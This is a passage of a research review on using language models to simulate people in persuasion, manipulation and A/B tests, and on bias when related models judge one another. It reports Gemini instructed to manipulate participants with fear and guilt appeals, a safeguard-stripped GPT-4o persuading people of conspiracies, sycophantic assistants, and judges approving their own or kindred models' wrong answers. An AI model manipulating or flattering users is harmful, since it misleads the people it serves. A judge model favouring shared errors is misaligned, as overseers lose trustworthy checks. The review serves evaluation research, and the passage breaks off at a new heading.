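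Anthropic also tried replacing the participants with models, but the models' scores did not correlate well with people's. The company suggested that models might favor their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read, or lack the social understanding to judge what persuades people. Newer studies have looked more closely at what goes wrong.

A simulated person has to start with the same belief as the real person, respond to the same arguments, move by the same amount, and resist when the real person would. Matching the average shift isn't enough. If a chatbot moves 100 people by an average of 4 points on a 100-point scale, it may have moved everyone by 4 points, or ten people by 40 and the rest not at all. The second result is much more worrying if the chatbot claimed that a medicine is dangerous and those ten people stop taking it.

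### 391 people and their simulated counterparts

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared 391 people in the United Kingdom with simulations of the same individuals. The topics were universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, participants rated a statement on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments, rated the statement again, and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six models then simulated each participant, given the same comments and the person's demographics, personality scores and familiarity with the topic, as well as their starting opinion.

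The table shows how far the simulated final opinions were from the real ones, in points on the five-point scale.

| | Average error if opposite errors cancel | Average size of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama had a statistically significant bias in one direction. GPT-5 Mini had the second-largest errors but the least bias, because its overestimates for some people roughly cancelled out its underestimates for others. Even the smaller errors are less impressive than they look, because people often kept their original opinion, and a simulator that only repeated that opinion would often have been right.

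Most models also put too many simulated opinions at the neutral midpoint and too few at the extremes. The simulated people changed their opinions in response to the comments more often than real people did, but by smaller amounts.

Some models also reacted to wording that made little difference to people. Half the participants saw each statement in a reversed form. After reading the comments, Gemini's simulated participants lowered their support by 0.54 points when the statement said that everyone should receive a basic income, but by only 0.05 when it said the opposite. Real participants lowered theirs by 0.43 and 0.36, respectively.

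None of the models could predict which comments people would find convincing. The average Kendall's tau between a model's ranking and the person's was between −0.04 and 0.02, about what random rankings would produce. This is partly because participants disagreed so much that any individual's ranking would be hard to predict. The models ranked the comments much more consistently across personas, so they also failed to reproduce this disagreement.

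Pohl and colleagues found no clear evidence that assistant training causes these errors. They tested OLMo 3, an open model, at successive stages of training, and its accuracy did not consistently rise or fall.

### Why the starting belief matters so much

Removing the demographics and personality scores from the personas made no consistent difference to accuracy, but all six models failed without the starting opinions. When they had to guess those opinions from the rest of the persona, they produced too few strong views, and their final opinions were also significantly biased.

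In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) found similar problems when models simulated people responding to one another's opinions. In the original experiment, participants rated a political statement, saw how others had rated it, and could then change their own rating. Proma and colleagues gave 12 open models personas based on demographics and personality, and used them to simulate 341 participants' responses to statements about immigration and about oil and fuel.

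Overall, the starting opinions of 10 of the 12 models differed significantly from people's. Reasoning models disagreed with the statements more than people did, while most of the other models agreed more than people did. For individual participants, the highest correlation between real and simulated starting opinions was only 0.31.

The simulated participants also changed their ratings more than people did, and conformed more. Proma and colleagues measured conformity as the correlation between how far a participant's rating was from the average of the ratings they saw and how far they then moved their own. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55 for one small Llama model. The largest models in the study had about 120 billion parameters, so the best current models may simulate people better.

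These errors could build up in simulations of social networks, where each round's final opinions become the next round's starting opinions. Pohl and colleagues call this *simulation drift*. They tested only one round, so the drift is a prediction, but a plausible one given how badly the models did without real starting opinions.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 runs in which AI agents exchanged posts about a policy for ten rounds. When two persuaders argued for opposite sides, the agents' average opinion tended to finish near the one their underlying model gave with no persona or posts. This is a real result about networks of AI agents, but in a simulation of competing political campaigns, the model's own political leanings would largely have decided the outcome.

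### Which arguments change minds

Survey participants may say they have changed their minds just to please the researcher. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used evidence from ordinary debates instead. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. If a reply changes their view, they acknowledge it with a delta (Δ). Chen and colleagues collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight models then played the original poster and judged each reply separately.

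The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). Half the replies had succeeded, so chance agreement was 50%. Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, which means the models were right only 54% to 59% of the time. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with people.

The models could not have been perfectly accurate, because they knew nothing about the posters beyond their posts. Posters may also have changed their minds without awarding a delta, or been persuaded only after further discussion. It would help to know how well other people can predict a poster's reaction.

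The prompt had a much larger effect on how persuadable the models seemed. Chen and colleagues also asked each model to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, and all eight became more resistant. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed the most. It judged about 80% of replies persuasive when it played the poster but only about 20% when it observed, as calculated from its published error rates. Its accuracy only went from 54% to 53%. An experimenter could therefore make the same simulated people look gullible or stubborn by changing the prompt, and a check of overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the difference.

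Chen and colleagues suggest that role-playing encourages sycophancy because the argument is then addressed directly to the model. If so, experiments with simulated users could overstate how easily a chatbot manipulates people, since the chatbot also addresses its arguments directly to the model playing the user.

Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both people and models. But replies that used more words not found in the original post were more likely to persuade people and less likely to persuade models.

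Models also seemed less responsive to emotion. Replies that appealed only to emotion persuaded 42% of human posters but an average of 24% of simulated posters. This would be a serious flaw in a test of emotional manipulation, but the sample included only about 60 such replies. When replies combined emotion with logic and the writer's credibility, models were persuaded more often than people (66% against 57%).

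### A simulated person with explicit beliefs

A prompted model has no separate record of what its character believes, so nothing forces the character's opinions to change gradually or for a reason. Moore, Goodman and colleagues designed a simulated person that does keep such a record (*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, 2026). This simulated person is part of PersuasionTrace, their system for studying how beliefs change during a conversation.

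They first collected 255 conversations in which GPT-5 tried to persuade people, most of whom rated their belief after every message. In 84 conversations about whether social media is making people stupid, participants fell into two groups of similar size. One group's beliefs barely changed, while the other's changed a lot early on and then drifted part of the way back. Ratings taken only before and after the conversation would not have shown that reversal.

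The simulated person's beliefs form a *Bayesian network*, a set of statements linked by probabilities. For each claim under debate, a language model proposes four related beliefs and how they influence one another. For the claim about social media, one might be that short videos reduce people's attention span. A second model estimates how likely each combination of true and false beliefs is, which determines how much a change in one belief affects the others. The simulated person then processes each message in three steps:

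1. A language model splits the message into separate points. It notes which beliefs each point concerns, which way it pushes them, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or credibility.
2. A fixed formula updates the probabilities in the network.
3. A language model writes a reply that expresses the updated beliefs.

In the second step, each point has a force, f = (φ/3) × r, where r is the point's relevance to the belief, from 0 to 1, and φ is its rhetorical strength for this person. Each simulated person responds to only one of logic, emotion and credibility. The point's direction is u = 2(p − 0.5), where p runs from 0 (entirely against) to 1 (entirely in favor). The formula multiplies the odds of the belief by 1 + fu if u is positive, and divides them by 1 + f|u| if u is negative.

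Suppose the simulated person thinks there is a 40% chance that short videos reduce attention span, and a message makes a point with f = 0.5 and p = 0.9. Then u is 0.8, and the odds rise by a factor of 1.4, which raises the probability to 48%. Suppose also that the claim about social media is 80% likely if the belief about videos is true and 30% likely if it is false. Belief in the claim then rises from 50% to about 54%. The next message starts from these new values.

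Moore and colleagues compared this simulator with an ordinary prompted model and with one that had a description of the network in its prompt but used no fixed update formula.

| | Explicit beliefs | Prompted model | Prompted model with network description | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, scored by GPT-5.4 | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
| Gap between arguing for and against a claim (points) | 7.7 | 15.4 | 23.6 | – |
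| Extra movement when the persuader only repeats itself (points) | −6.9 | +7.6 | +9.8 | – |
| Error in predicting a real person's beliefs (points) | 14.3 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 15.1 |

The third row compares GPT-5's arguments with a persuader that only declared the claim true or false in every message. The declarations moved the prompted models more than the arguments did. In one case, the ordinary prompted model's rating went from 2.7 to 3.0 out of 100 after GPT-5's arguments, but from 2.7 to 92 after the declarations.

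Leaps like this probably explain much of the difference in human-likeness, because GPT-5.4 was given the belief ratings along with the conversation. The fixed formula makes such leaps unlikely because a message with little logic, emotion or credibility has little effect on the simulated person's beliefs. Describing the network in the prompt did not help, which suggests that the benefit came from calculating the update.

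The simulator's score of 81, against 80 for people, doesn't show that it behaves like a person, because no people judged the conversations and GPT-5.4 may have rewarded belief changes that merely looked sensible. The last row of the table is a better test because it compares simulators with real people who had similar starting beliefs. The advantage almost disappears in that row, but the comparison covered only one claim, and Moore and colleagues treat it as a pilot.

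All three simulators predicted people's beliefs slightly better than another person's responses did, but this isn't evidence that they are especially humanlike. Because individuals vary, predicting a typical response for everyone usually produces smaller errors than using one other person's response.

The formula also leaves out some ways people change their minds, such as coming to trust the persuader or feeling that an argument threatens their identity. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), which tested persuaders on a programmed rational target and then on people, raises the possibility that people volunteer information a persuader failed to ask for. A chatbot that does badly against a programmed target could therefore still do well against people.

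### Manipulation tests with real people

Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro directly compares simulated and human tests of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues asked people to rate a public policy, divide an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or choose between two health supplements. Participants then talked to Gemini or read a set of one-sided information cards, and answered again. In one condition, the researchers gave Gemini a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. In another, they told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

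The table shows how many of the people who initially disagreed with the side being promoted switched to it.

| | Information cards | Gemini, hidden goal only | Gemini, instructed to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Akbulut and colleagues also ran the public-policy conversations with simulated users prompted to have high or low expertise and high or low resistance to persuasion. A language model checked Gemini's replies for eight manipulative cues.

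| Replies with a manipulative cue | Hidden goal only | Instructed to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| With people | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| With simulated users | 22.3% | 64.5% |

The instructions made Gemini more manipulative by a similar factor with simulated users (2.9) and with people (3.4). But manipulative replies were more than twice as frequent with simulated users as with people. Akbulut and colleagues think this is because simulated users behaved differently in conversation.

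Neither count would have predicted the effect on people's opinions about public policy. The instructions more than tripled the frequency of manipulative replies to people, but the difference in the share of people who switched (46% versus 49%) was not statistically significant. In the health conversations, however, the same instructions significantly increased that share.

Some manipulative techniques even seemed to backfire. Participants were less likely to change their minds in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt. Those appeals may have put people off, or Gemini may have resorted to them when someone was already resisting. To reproduce this pattern, a simulated user would have to resist at the same points in a conversation as a real one.

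The effects also varied by country. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in how often they changed their beliefs or acted on them. A simulator that matches Americans could therefore mispredict how Indians respond.

An automated check also missed a difference in how much people's beliefs changed in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). In the experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. The model argued for a conspiracy theory with some participants and against one with others. An automated evaluator found that it followed its instructions to persuade 97% of the time when arguing for a conspiracy and 98% when arguing against one. But belief shifted by at least 40 points in only 7% of the people it tried to convince of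 a conspiracy, compared with 16% of those it tried to talk out of one. Small shifts were more common among the people it tried to convince.

Simulators like those in Pohl and colleagues' study would be poorly suited to finding this difference, because they produce too many small shifts and too few large ones.

The largest of these human studies is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Additional training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better prompts increased it by up to 27%. Both had more effect than tailoring messages to the individual or using a larger model. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

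AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, cautions in its account of the research that false claims were not necessarily more persuasive than true ones. A model that puts more information into its answers may run out of reliable facts. The inaccuracy could still distort a simulation of the experiment, because simulated users may know too much to believe the false claims.

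## Comparing two versions of an AI with simulated users

Simulated users seem well suited to comparing two versions of an assistant. A developer can give the same persona to two copies of a simulator, have each copy talk to a different version and rate it, and compare the ratings. Any error that affects both ratings equally cancels out.

The weakness of this design is that the two copies of the simulated user may not stay the same person. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, calls this *user drift*. In its example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to two health coaches. The simulator may reply as a serious athlete would when the first coach discusses exercise in technical terms, but as someone less active when the second keeps to general terms. If the user is more satisfied with the second coach, that coach may be better, or the simulator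 may have switched to a person who is easier to please.

### How the assistant changes the user

Participants in a randomized trial have their traits before the researcher assigns them to groups, and chance makes the groups similar on average, even in traits nobody measured. A persona prompt states only a few traits, and the language model infers the rest from everything in its context, including the assistant's messages. It learned to do this from text in which people's traits and circumstances are correlated. For example, athletes probably have more technical conversations about exercise, so the model may simulate a more athletic user when the assistant discusses exercise in technical terms, even though the same conversation wouldn't make a real person an athlete.

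Lin and colleagues express the problem with four symbols:

- A is the assistant, 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one.
- Y is the outcome, such as satisfaction. Y(a) is the outcome a user would have with assistant a.
- X is everything about the user that could matter.
- L is the part of X that the persona prompt states.

In a randomized trial, the average outcome with assistant a among people who fit the persona is

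E[Y(a) | L] = Σ E[Y | A = a, X, L] × P(X | L)

The sum runs over every kind of user who fits L. The first factor is how satisfied that kind of user is with the assistant, and the second is how common that kind of user is. A simulation produces something else:

E[Y | A = a, L] = Σ E[Y | A = a, X, L] × P(X | A = a, L)

Now suppose the mix of simulated users depends on the assistant. Easy-to-please users report a satisfaction of 0.9 and demanding users report 0.5, whichever assistant they use, so the two assistants are equally good. Half of real users are easy to please and half are demanding, but the new assistant's style leads the simulator to play an easy-to-please user 70% of the time.

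| | Easy to please (0.9) | Demanding (0.5) | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 50% | 50% | 0.70 |
| New assistant | 70% | 30% | 0.78 |

The new assistant appears to raise satisfaction by 0.08, although neither kind of user is more satisfied with it. Drift can also hide a real improvement. If the new assistant made everyone 0.05 more satisfied but shifted the simulated mix to 30% easy-to-please users, the average would fall to 0.67.

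To separate the bias from the assistant's effect, let m(a, b) be the average satisfaction with assistant a among the users that the simulator infers from assistant b. Adding and subtracting m(0, 1) splits the simulated difference in two:

m(1, 1) − m(0, 0) = [m(1, 1) − m(0, 1)] + [m(0, 1) − m(0, 0)]

The first bracket compares two assistants on the same users. The second compares two groups of users with the same assistant, so it measures only drift. In the table's example, the first is 0.78 − 0.78 = 0 and the second is 0.78 − 0.70 = 0.08. Lin and colleagues also break the difference down the other way, using m(1, 0), and average the two results.

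Simulating more users does not reduce this bias. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) simulated 67 past marketing experiments, using personas based on real customers. Showing both versions to every simulated customer, instead of splitting the customers into two groups, made the standard errors 2.4 times smaller. The simulated effects had the right direction 70% of the time but were still much too large. The study didn't measure drift, so drift may not be the cause of the overestimates. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) argues that running one persona through both conditions itself needs validation.

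### Prices that change the shopper

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) found the same kind of confounding in a simulated economic experiment and compared the results with people's answers. They had GPT-4o-mini play a grocery shopper and varied the prices of 40 products from zero to twice the normal price. When a product cost more, the simulated shopper also said it had paid more for that product last time and gave higher prices for competing products. An experimenter who changes one price wants everything else to stay the same, even though these prices do rise together in real shops.

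When about 1,000 people answered the same purchase questions, fewer of them said they would buy as the price rose. The simulated shoppers became more willing to buy as the price rose from very low levels, then less willing as it rose further. The simulator also treated cheaper products as closer to their expiration dates, which may help explain why the simulated shoppers were less willing to buy at very low prices.

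### Checking traits that should not change

Researchers can't observe everything a simulator has inferred about its user, but they can ask the simulated user about some of it. Lin and colleagues borrow a method from epidemiology, the *negative control outcome*, which is an outcome the intervention could not affect in reality. For example, an assistant can't change a user's race, so if simulated users report different races in the two conditions, they are different people. A good control must also be related to the traits that affect the outcome being studied. Asking about eye color probably wouldn't help researchers detect a shift towards easy-to-please users.

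They measure the difference in a control Z by its total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(Z | A = 1, L) − P(Z | A = 0, L)|

The sum runs over the possible answers. The distance is 0 if the answers have the same distribution in both conditions and 1 if no answer occurs in both. If Z is whether the user is easy to please, the distance in the invented example is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. Multiplying this distance by the 0.4 difference in satisfaction gives the bias of 0.08, but only because Z is exactly the trait that matters.

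Chance alone makes the measured distance greater than zero. Lin and colleagues ran most personas 30 times in each condition. If a trait splits users evenly, 30 runs would give an average distance of about 0.10 even without drift. They used only five runs for Gemini 3 Flash, which would give about 0.25. A useful baseline would be the distance between two batches of simulated users in the same condition.

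Lin and colleagues tested six models in surveys and in conversations with an assistant that recommended books or movies. The personas initially included only age and sex.

| | Survey | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| What differed | A statement that border security should be a high or a low priority | Whether the assistant was positive or negative about a title |
| Outcome | Priority given to reducing illegal immigration | How likely the user was to read or watch it |
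| Negative controls | Race, citizenship, party, ideology and five other policy priorities | Race, citizenship, party, ideology and whether the user had heard of the title |

The controls generally differed substantially between conditions. In the movie conversations, however, GPT-OSS-20B and the small Gemma-3-4B drifted very little. Lin and colleagues suggest that weaker models drift less because they are worse at inferring a user's traits. If so, the problem could grow as models improve. The evidence for this is weak, though, because Gemma-3-4B had particularly large drift in the survey.

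Some of the measured drift in the survey may be a real effect, since a person who has just read about border and national security might sincerely give terrorism a higher priority. Race and citizenship are safer controls, but they can miss drift. For some models, demographic controls barely differed in the book conversations, even though the estimated effect kept changing as the researchers added detail to the personas.

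### Fixing more of the persona

To reduce drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about further traits after the intervention, such as how easily other people influence them. For each persona, they choose one set of answers at random from the two conditions, add it to the prompt, and run both conditions again. They repeat this with more traits to reduce the distance.

In the invented example, this would make 60% of users easy to please in both conditions, halfway between 50% and 70%. Both assistants would score 0.74, so the comparison would correctly show no difference between them, though both scores would still be higher than the 0.70 that real users report.

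The method reduced drift in the survey. In the recommendation conversations, it worked well for Gemma-4-31B but did little for GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated effects changed during the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had distorted the original estimates. But Lin and colleagues did not test the interventions on people, so the settled estimates could still be wrong.

For several models in the survey, drift increased when the researchers added region, income, education and marital status, which persona prompts typically include. It fell after they added religion, and fell further after they added questions related to the topic, such as whether the user worked in an industry that often employs immigrants.

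Extra detail can also make the simulated person less realistic. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a competing product, simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and otherwise refused, whereas real shoppers often ignore such comparisons. In another test, as the researchers expanded the persona from 14 characteristics to 30, the error fell at first and then rose.

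A prompt also can't reliably neutralize a trait by stating that the user doesn't care about it. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one trait in a persona, such as appetite for risk, and checked whether unrelated choices changed too, such as the color of a phone case. Almost none did when the persona included a definite color preference, but when it stated that the user had no preference, unrelated choices still changed in 38% to 76% of 477 test scenarios, depending on the model.

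In a simulated investment decision, swapping the brochure colors of two funds changed the estimated effect of risk appetite by an average of 25.5 percentage points. Two of the models showed large shifts even though at least 97% of the time they correctly reported that the user didn't care about color. Negative controls can also miss this problem, because a simulator may give the same answers about a trait in both conditions and still behave as if the trait had changed.

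Gui and Toubia's preferred solution is to tell the model about the experiment. They explained that the price came from a random draw and asked the model to predict the customer's choice. This reduced the error for every GPT model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. GPT-4o-mini's average error in the share of people who would buy fell from 53 percentage points to 40, which is still very large. (Always guessing 50% could never be off by more than 50 points.)

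The new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting customers' behavior. Chen, Chen and Li found that a similar change made simulated people harder to persuade, so the information about randomization may not explain all of the improvement. Gui and Toubia also tested single purchase decisions, where the model didn't have to hold a conversation as the customer.

### The right users with the wrong reactions

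Eliminating drift would correct only the mix of users, and the simulator must also react to each assistant as those users would. In Li and Ji's climate study, language models' estimates of the messages' effects had errors about twice as large as those of simple regression models. Li and Ji did not measure drift, which could account for some of that error, but another of their tests suggests that the reactions themselves were wrong.

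They rewrote three of the messages to weaken or reverse their arguments. GPT-4o-mini's predictions about beliefs and policy support generally moved in the expected direction, but its predictions about climate-friendly action did not follow the arguments consistently. Telling the model that behavior usually changes less than attitudes reduced its error in predicting action by 2 points for one message, made almost no difference for another, and increased it by 8 points for the third.

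A developer could not have found these errors by checking how well the simulator matched people's answers. Across countries, the error on individual answers and the error on effects correlated at only 0.10. Of the ten countries where GPT-4o-mini predicted answers best, only three were among the ten where it predicted effects best. Two other experiments, covering 12 and 27 countries, also found no consistent relationship.

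Errors also cancel less in comparisons than a developer might hope. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) compared six simulators with survey answers from 12 countries. The average error fell only slightly, from 19.9 points for single countries to 16.6 points for differences between countries. The remaining errors don't have a predictable direction. Hut and Masoero's simulated effects were too large, while the simulation in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) recovered only 39% of the human effect before calibration with human data.

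### A sycophantic assistant against a plain one

Comparisons involving sycophancy may be especially prone to drift, because people with different tastes choose different assistants. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between chatbots, those who picked the sycophantic one were more likely to say it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. If people choose this way in everyday life, flattering replies will often go to users who enjoy them. A simulator that has learned this pattern could treat a flattering reply as evidence that the user it is simulating likes flattery.

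Suppose a simulated user tells two assistants about missing a friend's wedding for work. The sycophantic assistant praises the user's dedication, and the other suggests apologizing. The simulator might then play the user as proud and easily pleased in the first conversation and as someone who resents criticism in the second, so the ratings would come from two different people.

Matching the human result would not show that simulated users react as people do. In Naveed and Fain's study, people gave the ordinary assistant an average satisfaction rating of 4.41 out of 5 and the objective version 3.76. A simulation could reproduce that difference only because a friendlier assistant leads the simulator to play people who give higher ratings. Its ratings of the next version of the assistant could then easily be wrong.

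To check for drift, the developer could ask the simulated users about their age, their job, how long they have known the friend and how they usually take criticism. Asking how sure they now are that they are right would be a poor control, because Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy changes that confidence in real people. Holding their confidence fixed would remove part of the harm the experiment is meant to measure.

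Ren and colleagues' results suggest giving the simulated users definite attitudes, so that some like flattery and others dislike it. The developer could then compare the two versions within each group and weight the results by each group's share of real users, which would have to be estimated from human data. But users who don't care either way would still be hard to simulate.

One simulated user can instead judge both conversations together, as the twins in Kirk and colleagues' PRISM-X did, so that any traits the model infers apply to both. This should reduce drift in the ratings, though the conversations may already have drifted. The method also can't show how using only one of the assistants would change someone's beliefs, because the simulated user has seen both.

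## Circularity when one model family plays both the AI and its overseer

Researchers who simulate people often use whatever model they already have, so the policy, the simulated user and the judge may be the same model or related models. If they have all learned the same false claim, the judge can accept it in the policy's answer, and the experiment will count that answer as a success.

Models can be related in four ways that matter here, and each hides a different error.

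- The policy and the simulated user can be the same model. This hides misunderstandings, because the user knows the same facts as the assistant and expresses itself in the same way. Williams and colleagues did this in most of their settings.
- The policy and its judge can come from the same family, such as GPT or Qwen. This hides the mistakes they have in common. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a Qwen3 model grade its own answers to math problems.
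- The judge can have learned from text written by the policy's family, or the policy from text written by the judge's. This hides a preference for a familiar style. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, give the example of the AlpacaEval leaderboard, where GPT-4 judged the Vicuna models, which had learned from the output of OpenAI's models.
- A related model can check whether a simulator is realistic. This hides flaws that neither model recognizes as flaws. Huang, for instance, used GPT-6.1 Sol to label the behavior of simulated users played by Sol itself and by its relative Luna.

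### Mistakes that coincide

Suppose two judges each give the wrong verdict on 20% of answers. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of answers, but if their errors coincide, both are wrong on 20% and the second judge adds nothing. A developer can't tell which case applies from each judge's accuracy, because it is 80% in both.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this overlap, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). For multiple-choice questions it has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

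κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option if each draws an answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × w

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and w is the average of 1/(number of options − 1). Together, these determine how often the models would agree if their mistakes were unrelated and fell evenly on the wrong options. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than that, and a κ of 1 means they always agree.

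Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly have a chance agreement of 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If they miss the same questions and choose the same wrong options, κ is 1. If they miss the same questions but always choose different wrong options, they agree 80% of the time and κ is 0.42. An older measure, error consistency, is 1 in both cases because it depends only on whether each answer is right.

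Goel and colleagues had nine models judge open-ended answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the more of its answers the judge marked as correct, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models resemble capable judges and also deserve higher marks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

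*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement must come from wrong options that would tempt anyone. But pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs, and so did pairs of highly accurate models, even from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued, choosing a judge from another company offers less protection against shared errors than it used to.

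Kim and colleagues also treated one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. The resulting error has a simple form:

judged accuracy − true accuracy = share of questions where both give the same wrong answer − share where only the graded model is right

A judge therefore tends to overrate models weaker than itself, especially, in this study, models from its own company. It underrates models better than itself because it marks their correct answers wrong when it doesn't know them. Shared errors usually raise a policy's score, but a sufficiently capable policy can score too low.

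### Self-preference or better answers?

A judge that usually chooses its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated the two explanations by using math, factual and programming questions with known answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. When exactly one of the two answers to a math problem was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that choice was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

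Both figures can be true because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose its answer is correct in 96 of 100 such pairs, and it chooses its own answer in all 96 and in three of the other four. Then it is right 97% of the time when it chooses its own answer, but it has caught only one of its four mistakes, and those four cases are where an overseer is most useful.

Even the 86% may not show that models favor themselves, because a judge that can't solve a problem may fail to recognize the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and counts as self-preference only the extra support the judge gives its own. When this baseline was applied to four earlier sets of experiments, about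 half of the results lost statistical significance. On one reading task, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average of 33.5% of its vote, and gave the replacements 7.6 points more. Other models still favored themselves. On general instructions, Gemma-2-9B gave its own inferior answers 43.5% of its vote, 22.9 points more than it gave the replacements.

This is good evidence against much of the earlier work on self-preference, but it is less reassuring about oversight. If another model makes the same mistake as the judge, the judge may accept the mistake from both. The baseline will then correctly show no self-preference, even though the judge has approved a wrong answer.

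*Who Judges Matters* by Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) also found bias towards a whole family, even after accounting for response quality. Judges from four open families compared the families' responses to 194 prompts, in both orders, and no judge saw its own writing. The researchers measured how much more support the same responses got from related judges than from unrelated ones. The difference was 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 for Qwen, 7.6 for Yi and 8.4 for Gemma. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others gave a bias of 16 points for Qwen's judge and none for Yi's, mainly because Qwen's responses were the best and Yi's the worst.

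The effect did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human opinions of the responses, although their two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the items. Familiarity may explain much of the effect, since judges assigned each token of their own family's text about twice the probability they assigned to tokens of other text, and controlling for this reduced the effect by 61%. The bias averaged 6.7 points, which is too small to hide a large difference in quality but could easily change the order of similar models, since most adjacent models in AlpacaEval's top ten were only one or two points apart.

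### Preference leakage

A judge can also favor a policy from another family if the policy was trained on the judge's outputs. Li and colleagues call this *preference leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, trained a copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three larger models judge the students.

Their leakage score uses two students and their two teachers, with the teachers as judges. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives it 40%. GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the average of 50%. The leakage score averages this excess over the two students. Because it compares the same student's win rates under two judges, a student doesn't raise the score merely by being better.

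| How the judge is related to the source of the student's data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The source had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

These figures are for GPT-4o and Gemini. There was almost no leakage between GPT-4o and Llama, perhaps because the two models have similar preferences. Relatedness therefore does not always produce a measurable bias.

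The judges could not recognize their own students' writing, but a simple text classifier told the three students apart 82% of the time. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove their characteristic style, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. This suggests that judges respond to style without recognizing its source, so hiding the author's name won't solve the problem.

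Leakage was much lower (5.2%) when the students learned from the teachers' preferences between pairs of answers rather than from the teachers' own answers. Learning from preferences is closer to training on a simulated rater's labels, so the 23.6% figure probably overstates the problem for that kind of training. In all of these experiments, the policy had learned from the judge or a model related to it. A judge that had learned from the policy's family should have a similar bias. Li and colleagues' definition covers this case, but they did not test it.

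On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 ranked the three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than human voters on LMArena did. That is consistent with leakage, but three models are too few to rule out other explanations.

### Why more judges add so little

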